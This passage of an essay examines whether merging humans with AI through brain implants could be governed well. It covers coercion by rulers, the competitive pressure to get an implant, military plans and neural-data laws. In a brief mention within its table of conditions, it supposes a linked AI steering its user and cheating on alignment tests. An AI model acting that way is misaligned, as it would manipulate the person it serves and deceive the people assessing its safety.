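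Two changes would make this much easier. The first is people choosing to merge with machines. Rafferty expects this to happen through a series of reasonable steps, such as treating Parkinson's disease and then helping workers compete, until a government only has to take over devices that people already have. The second is a device that could both read and alter brain activity without surgery, though no existing device can do this to the extent the argument requires.

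A ruler might also implant only the generals, ministers and secret police, whose defection often brings down a dictatorship. Ten robots would take about two years to implant 50,000 of them. This seems more plausible than implanting a whole nation, and it would target the people whose hidden doubts matter most. But these people also have guns and access to the ruler, and the prospect of a brain implant might give them a good reason to rebel.

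### Whether resisters could use the technology too

Rafferty suggests that resisters could free people by hacking the implants or disabling them with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. Such a pulse could also shut down hospitals and other people's medical implants. Hacking is more precise, but it requires a flaw the government hasn't found, and a government could use the same kind of flaw against people in free countries. Limiting the technology's spread would also be difficult. Governments can track the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, but implants need no comparably rare material, and companies hope to sell them to the public.

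Resisters, who have to trust one another, might also use brain interfaces to check that new members were not informers. But they depend on secrecy more than the government does. If the police captured one member and implanted a device, they might learn the names of all the others. Better mind reading would therefore probably help the government more, unless the resisters could stop it from getting the devices.

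Shulman saw a larger benefit in agreements between countries. If mind reading worked, national leaders could show that they had no secret weapons program or were not breaking a deal to limit AI. This could let countries slow a dangerous race without the kind of world government Caplan feared. Inspectors from the other side would need to check the equipment, because a leader who controlled the device could make a lie look like the truth.

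## What managing a merger well would require

A supporter of merging could accept every danger described so far and still argue that a merger would protect people if governments and companies managed it well. Testing that claim requires defining "managed well" as a set of conditions that a real merger would either meet or fail. Seven seem necessary, because each guards against a failure that could leave people worse off than if nobody had merged.

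| Condition | How someone could check it | Failure it prevents | What could secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse | People who decline keep similar jobs, pay and services | Competition makes everyone merge | Law within a country; agreement between states for armies |
| Wide access | Among people who want a device, the poor get one as often as the rich | A small enhanced class dominates the rest | Law and public money |
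| Removal without lasting harm | Former users do as well on tests as they did before the implant | Users cannot leave | Mostly design, plus laws on repairs |
| Local control of brain data | The decoder works with its network connection off | Companies or governments monitor people's thoughts | Design, backed by law |
| Separate permission for writing | Stimulation stays off until the user agrees to that particular use | Outsiders change what people feel or want | Design, backed by law |
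| Proven alignment before connecting an AI | The AI passes independent tests, including some where cheating would pay | A linked AI steers its user | Research first; a law can only demand the result |
| No decisive head start | No army, company or ruling group gains power that others cannot check | Lasting dictatorship | Agreement between states, and limits on power at home |

Safeguards built into a device are often the cheapest, but a government can order the manufacturer to remove them. The conditions that rely on these safeguards therefore also need laws that bind the government.

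The first and last conditions get harder to meet as the merger gets better. If a link let its users keep up with superintelligence, everyone else would be about as far behind those users as behind the AI, and refusing the link would put a person at a severe disadvantage. Healthy people can easily refuse today's implants, but these implants don't protect anyone from AI.

### Why a legal right to refuse may not be enough

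Two hypothetical programmers, Ana and Ben, compete for the same contracts. An implant leaves its user 4 points worse off, counting the surgery, the medical risk and the lost privacy. If only one of them has one, that person takes work worth 10 points from the other.

| | Ben refuses | Ben merges |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | 0 each | Ana −10, Ben +6 |
| Ana merges | Ana +6, Ben −10 | −4 each |

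If Ben refuses, Ana gets 6 by merging and 0 by refusing. If he merges, she gets −4 by merging and −10 by refusing. She does better by merging either way, and so does he. Both therefore sign valid consent forms and merge without being forced. Each ends up with −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither merged.

A supporter could object that the example ignores any benefits an implant might have besides beating a rival. If it also let each of them do new work worth 5 points, both would come out ahead, at +1. Literacy seems to have worked like this. It is close to compulsory for anyone who wants a job, yet few people regret learning to read. So whether people benefit overall depends largely on how much of the advantage comes at other people's expense. Nearly all of it does in competing for a promotion or fighting a battle, but much less does in medical research.

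A government could free Ana and Ben from this trap without banning implants. It would only have to reduce the prize for being the only one to merge, say from 10 points to 3, so that it is less than the points each loses by merging. Merging would then leave either of them a point worse off, whatever the other did. Chess tournaments do something similar when they ban computer help.

People differ in how reluctant they are to merge with machines. In an office of ten, one worker might want an implant anyway, another might get one once one colleague had it, a third after two colleagues, and so on up to the last, who waits for all nine others. All ten end up with implants. If the second worker had waited for two colleagues instead of one, the process would have stopped after a single implant. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this model in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical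 one doesn't. It suggests that protecting people who refuse does the most good while few people have merged.

Expecting other people to get implants can have the same effect as their actually getting them. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay describes a technology industry that thinks it cannot beat the logic of scale and so must join it. Even the most reluctant worker in an office would merge at once if she were sure that everyone else was about to.

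In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball is deeply skeptical of early regulation. But because he expects people who merge to outcompete the rest, "perhaps comically so", he concludes that governments will probably have to protect those who opt out.

American law already protects some people who would refuse an implant. Under a standard the Supreme Court set in 2023, an employer has to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would place a substantial burden on the business. Someone who refused an implant on religious grounds could probably rely on this while implants offered only small gains. If merged colleagues did twice as much work, the employer could argue much more convincingly that keeping that person was a substantial burden.

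### Soldiers and rival armies

Soldiers have to obey orders, so they have less freedom than most workers to refuse a risky device. Erler and Müller therefore consider pressure to accept one especially relevant to the military. They think pressure on civilians to have brain surgery is less of a concern for the foreseeable future.

An implant that passed its trials might become harder for soldiers to refuse, as the anthrax vaccine did after the FDA approved it. The US armed forces began making vaccination against anthrax compulsory in 1998 and punished hundreds of people who refused. A federal judge halted the program in 2004 because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. The FDA approved that use the next year, and the Pentagon later made the vaccine compulsory again for some troops.

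The best-known military plans are several years old:

- In 2021, British and German defense planners concluded in a joint study that national interest, and not ethical argument, might decide whether countries augment people, because those that held back could lose influence and security to those that went ahead.
- In December 2020, France's military ethics committee approved research on augmented soldiers, with limits intended to protect their free will. The defense minister, Florence Parly, warned that other countries might not share France's scruples.
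- In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose six teams to develop two-way brain interfaces that able-bodied troops could use without surgery.

Erler and Müller, drawing on work from 2019 and 2020, say that the US and Chinese militaries were reportedly considering silent brain-to-brain communication. Other proposals included controlling drone swarms by thought and dampening soldiers' pain and fear. Dampening pain and fear would require writing to the brain. A soldier who feels less fear might find it easier to carry out an order he would otherwise refuse.

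None of this shows that any army has put implants in healthy soldiers. But the British and German planners reasoned much as Ana and Ben did, and no government has authority over two rival armies to change the rewards they compete for.

Rival countries could agree not to merge their soldiers, though each would be tempted to cheat. Using the table's numbers, an army that cheats gains 6 points if its rival never finds out, and ends up at −4 if the rival finds out and merges too. If p is the chance of detection, the average payoff from cheating is 6 × (1 − p) − 4 × p, which is positive if p is below 60 percent. Mergers would be harder for inspectors to detect than missile silos, because a headset fits in a drawer and few armies would let a rival scan their soldiers' heads. Countries did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had made much use of them. That was easier because these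 lasers offered no decisive advantage, whereas merging might offer one if it worked as supporters hope.

### Who wants an implant, and who could get one

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about a brain chip that would let them process information faster and more accurately. Twenty percent said they would want one, and 78 percent said they would not. Fifty-six percent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 percent thought it would be a good one, and the rest were unsure. Many said they would find the chip more acceptable if it at least partly met either of two conditions above: 59 percent if people could turn its effects on and off, and 53 percent if it didn't require surgery.

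In a 2016 survey, also by Pew, 32 percent wanted an implant that would greatly improve their concentration and ability to process information. The 2021 survey worded the question differently, so its lower figure may not mean that people changed their minds. Both surveys predate Neuralink's first human implant. People also answered them when nobody had such a chip, and Ana and Ben didn't want one either until they had to compete.

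Even a government that wanted everyone to have an implant would struggle to provide them. At 2.4 million operations a year, the rate of 1,000 busy surgical robots, it would take 108 years to reach 260 million American adults. Ten times as many robots would still need about 11 years. If each implant cost $50,000, which is only a guess, the total would be $13 trillion. Somebody would have to decide who went first, and the first recipients would have years of advantage over the last. A device that didn't require surgery would remove much of this problem.

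Wide access also makes implants harder to refuse. Few employers could require an implant that only the rich could buy, but if anyone could get one for free, employers could expect every applicant to have one, as they do with phones.

### Leaving without lasting harm

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. The company, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. The operation went well, but she said she never felt as safe again.

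Second Sight, which made an artificial retina, let its users keep the hardware but stopped supporting it, and by 2022 more than 350 people had unmaintained devices in their eyes. This condition therefore has to protect users who want to keep using a device after its maker drops it, as well as those who want to stop. One way might be a law requiring manufacturers to set aside money for repairs and to publish enough of their designs for others to do the work.

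Doctors could check for dependence by testing users before surgery and then once a year, with the device switched off for several days before each yearly test. A drop below the original score would suggest that the brain had lost an ability, although in a patient with a disease like ALS it might only mean that the disease had progressed. A merger that replaces parts of the brain would fail this condition because the user could not return to their earlier state.

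### Control over data and stimulation

According to an article that Huxiu republished in September 2026, the Neurorights Foundation reviewed 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that all but one had unrestricted access to their users' brain data. Two-thirds could share it with others, and two had already sold some.

Engineers could prevent much of this by decoding the signals inside the device and sending out only what the user had confirmed. Running the AI locally would be harder, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, far too much for an implant or a phone. A person who wanted to merge with the strongest AI would therefore have to use a company's servers, at least for now. Local decoding could still keep unspoken words private, but the company would see everything the user chose to send. Local decoding would also make decoders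 improve more slowly unless enough users volunteered their recordings.

Courts will have to decide what data about the mind the police may demand. Ball wants much stronger legal protection for such data and asks what a warrant or subpoena for it should look like. American courts let the police take a suspect's blood but not force a confession, and a recording of silent speech resembles both a blood sample and a confession in some ways.

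Writing to the brain needs its own permission because agreeing to let a device read brain activity is very different from agreeing to let it change that activity. The Huxiu article describes an experiment in which Columbia University neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his team trained mice to drink when stripes on a screen moved up and down and to stop when they moved sideways. They recorded which neurons responded, turned the screen off, and used a laser to activate the same neurons. The mice licked as often and as quickly as if they had seen the stripes. A laser alone couldn't do this to a person, because human neurons don't respond to light unless they are altered first. But the experiment shows that a device can create a perception that an animal apparently cannot tell from a real one.

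The closest thing to a law on this was an earlier version of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It would have required manufacturers to get a user's written consent for "each and every category of action" before letting an interface bypass the user's conscious decisions. Withdrawing consent would have had to be at least as easy as giving it, and consent would not have counted if it was obtained by stimulating the user's brain without their awareness. Each violation could have cost up to $10,000. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) called the consent rule an outlier among the bills then before state legislatures.

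The draft defined unconscious manipulation as the use of electrical or optical stimuli, which would leave out ultrasound, the method Merge Labs seems most likely to use. Its rule requiring consent to bypass a person's decisions also applied only to the manufacturer, not to an employer or police force that used the device. Legislators could have fixed both problems, but they removed the rule and the penalties instead. The act that the Vermont General Assembly passed and the governor signed on May 18, 2026, recognizes a right to change one's decision about neurotechnology and a right to protection from unauthorized alterations of the mind, but it provides no specific way to enforce either. An advisory council has until January 15, 2027, to recommend further protections.

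### Safe AI and equal power

No current test could show that an AI is safe to connect to a brain, so nobody can meet the alignment condition yet. A law could still require evidence before connection, much as drug regulators do. It would have to deal with updates. If a developer changed its AI every month and each review took six months, the regulator would always be approving a version six updates old. Developers could freeze the approved version, but its users would fall behind people with newer AI, which defeats the purpose of merging to keep up.

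The condition on early access is the hardest to meet because people disagree about what would satisfy it. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay divides the AI industry into a faction around Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which wants powerful AI in the hands of individuals, and one led by Anthropic, which wants it centralized to keep it from authoritarian rulers. The division is crude, but it describes a real choice. Giving everyone the technology means giving it to people who would misuse it, while restricting it gives a head start to whoever decides on the restrictions. Limits on the AI itself might help more than limits on implants, since current implants give their users no advantage that could threaten a government.

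### Which rules exist, and whether they bind

Chile was the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. The 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that makes EEG headsets, to delete the brain data it had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one. The amendment is legally binding, and the case shows that a single user can win against a foreign company. But Girardi chose to wear the headset and could take it off at any time, so the ruling would do little for someone whose employer expected them to have an implant.

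By December 2026, six US states had passed laws on neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's governor signed a bill on September 2 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*) that adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data from January 1, 2027 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law*, 2026). More may follow, since Cooley counted nine new bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026 (*Your Brain, Their Rules*, 2026). One of the nine applied only to government bodies, which matters because consumer privacy laws generally regulate businesses, not the police.

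In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) observes that most states have just added neural data to an existing list of sensitive data, and argues that this is not enough. Such laws rely heavily on the user's consent, and someone who needs an implant to speak is likely to accept almost any terms. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for rules based on how the data is used, partly so that basic research can continue. Such rules could also cover a company that inferred people's moods from their eye movements without recording brain activity.

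California has come closest to regulating use at work. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes devices that predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. The law covers public and private employers, takes effect January 1, 2027, and carries penalties of up to $500 per violation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026). But it concerns monitoring, so an employer that never looked at its workers' brain data could promote the fastest ones without breaking the law, even if all of those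 promoted had implants.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data only case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

The U.S. Senate's *MIND Act of 2025* would start to fill the gap with an FTC study. The FTC would recommend which uses to prohibit even when the person consents, compare storing brain data locally with storing it in the cloud, and consider how to maintain people's implants after a trial ends. These topics match the conditions better than most state laws do. But the only binding part would limit what federal agencies buy and operate, and it could take two years and eight months to begin: a year for the study, 180 days for guidance, 60 days to make the guidance binding, and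 another year before the limits applied. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *MIND Act of 2025*, listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the only text that directly addresses pressure to merge. In November 2025 its member states adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding guidance. The Recommendation calls on states to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnological enhancement, and enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. It also calls on governments to keep the technology affordable and advises against non-therapeutic use in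 children (Smedley, 2025). "Indirect pressure" seems to cover Ana and Ben, but a government that took the phrase literally would have to stop people from gaining any advantage by merging.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses techniques beyond a person's awareness to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one way to do this. It also bans most AI that infers emotions at work or in schools. Military and national security uses are exempt. Two sets of non-binding advice followed in autumn 2026: the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, written for the European Commission, and a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on safeguarding brain data for research and commerce (LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*).

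In February 2024 China published ethics guidelines for brain-interface researchers, which are not law. They favor medical uses but allow some work on enhancement, such as improving attention or memory, if it is strictly regulated and the benefit is clear. China's 2021 privacy law binds companies and requires separate consent for sensitive data such as health records, but it is less strict with state bodies. In 2025 seven government departments set out a plan to build a world-leading brain-interface industry by 2030, so the government would have to restrain a technology it is also promoting.

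Medical-device approval is the strictest control on implants, because companies cannot sell them without it. But the FDA considers a device's effects on the patients it is meant for, not on people who refuse it. Even if the FDA approved an implant only for ALS, American doctors could use it for other purposes, so a healthy person could buy one if a surgeon were willing to implant it.

| Condition | Closest existing rule | Does it bind? | Main gap |
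|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse | UNESCO's call to prohibit pressure to use enhancement | No | Nothing protects people who lose out to merged rivals |
| Wide access | UNESCO's call for affordable neurotechnology | No | Nobody has to pay for it |
| Removal without lasting harm | FDA device rules | Yes | Users may lose support if the company fails |
| Local control of brain data | Chile's constitution and US state laws | Yes | They regulate permission more than where data stays |
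| Separate permission for writing | Vermont's act; the EU ban on hidden manipulation | Yes, but Vermont's has no penalties | No general rule requires consent for each use |
| Proven alignment before connecting an AI | None written for linked AI | No | No adequate test exists |
| No decisive head start | None | No | Armies and security services are mostly exempt |

### How fast to go, and whether to go at all

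People who want to move faster, such as McConaghy, think the danger from AI is too urgent for developers to wait for rules. Ball also supports the developers. He wants officials to "create knowledge rather than rules" at this stage, because heavy regulation tends to reduce people's options and is hard to reverse.

Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, offer some support for the view that early rules will be poor. They argue that institutions always lag behind technology, partly because nobody can tell whether a rule works until it has been in use for a while. But the same lag is a reason to slow the technology down, since in the office example a rule introduced after the tenth implant would protect no one.

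A second group would develop protective uses first, as Bostrom proposed for technology in general. They might build privacy locks before better decoders of inner speech, allow only devices that read brain activity for years before allowing any that alter it, and record volunteers' brains for alignment research before connecting anyone to an AI. This ordering fits the conditions best, and it could start now. But a decoder that lets a paralyzed woman speak again could also help an interrogator, and delaying it would first harm patients like her.

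Limiting implants to medical use would avoid most of the pressure on healthy people while letting patients keep the benefits. However, treatment is hard to separate from enhancement. Erler and Müller point out that a paralyzed person who controls a computer by thought has regained an ordinary ability through an extraordinary one, and they call such cases therapeutic enhancements. Similarly, if a 75-year-old's memory has declined as much as is typical for that age, a doctor could describe an implant that restored it as either treatment or enhancement. A medical limit would also not help people who believe that only a merger can save them from AI.

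Others would refuse to merge, often for religious reasons. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* reports that Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical continues a recent trend of highlighting serious dangers in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Most of the encyclical concerns AI, which the pope wants to "disarm", by which he partly means freeing it from monopolistic control. He insists that neither he nor the Church opposes technological progress, so it would be wrong to read his warning about transhumanism as rejecting implants for the sick.

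Catholic teaching holds that people's dignity doesn't depend on their abilities. Someone who accepts this can agree that AI will outperform everyone and still deny that people must upgrade themselves to keep their worth. This is a good answer to the fear of becoming obsolete, but not to the fear of an AI that kills people. Believers also don't all agree, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, regards technology as one way people can become more like God.

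A community can refuse a technology for generations, as the Amish have done with much of modern life. But the Amish live in a country whose army defends them, and they needed a Supreme Court ruling in 1972 to be allowed to take their children out of school after eighth grade.
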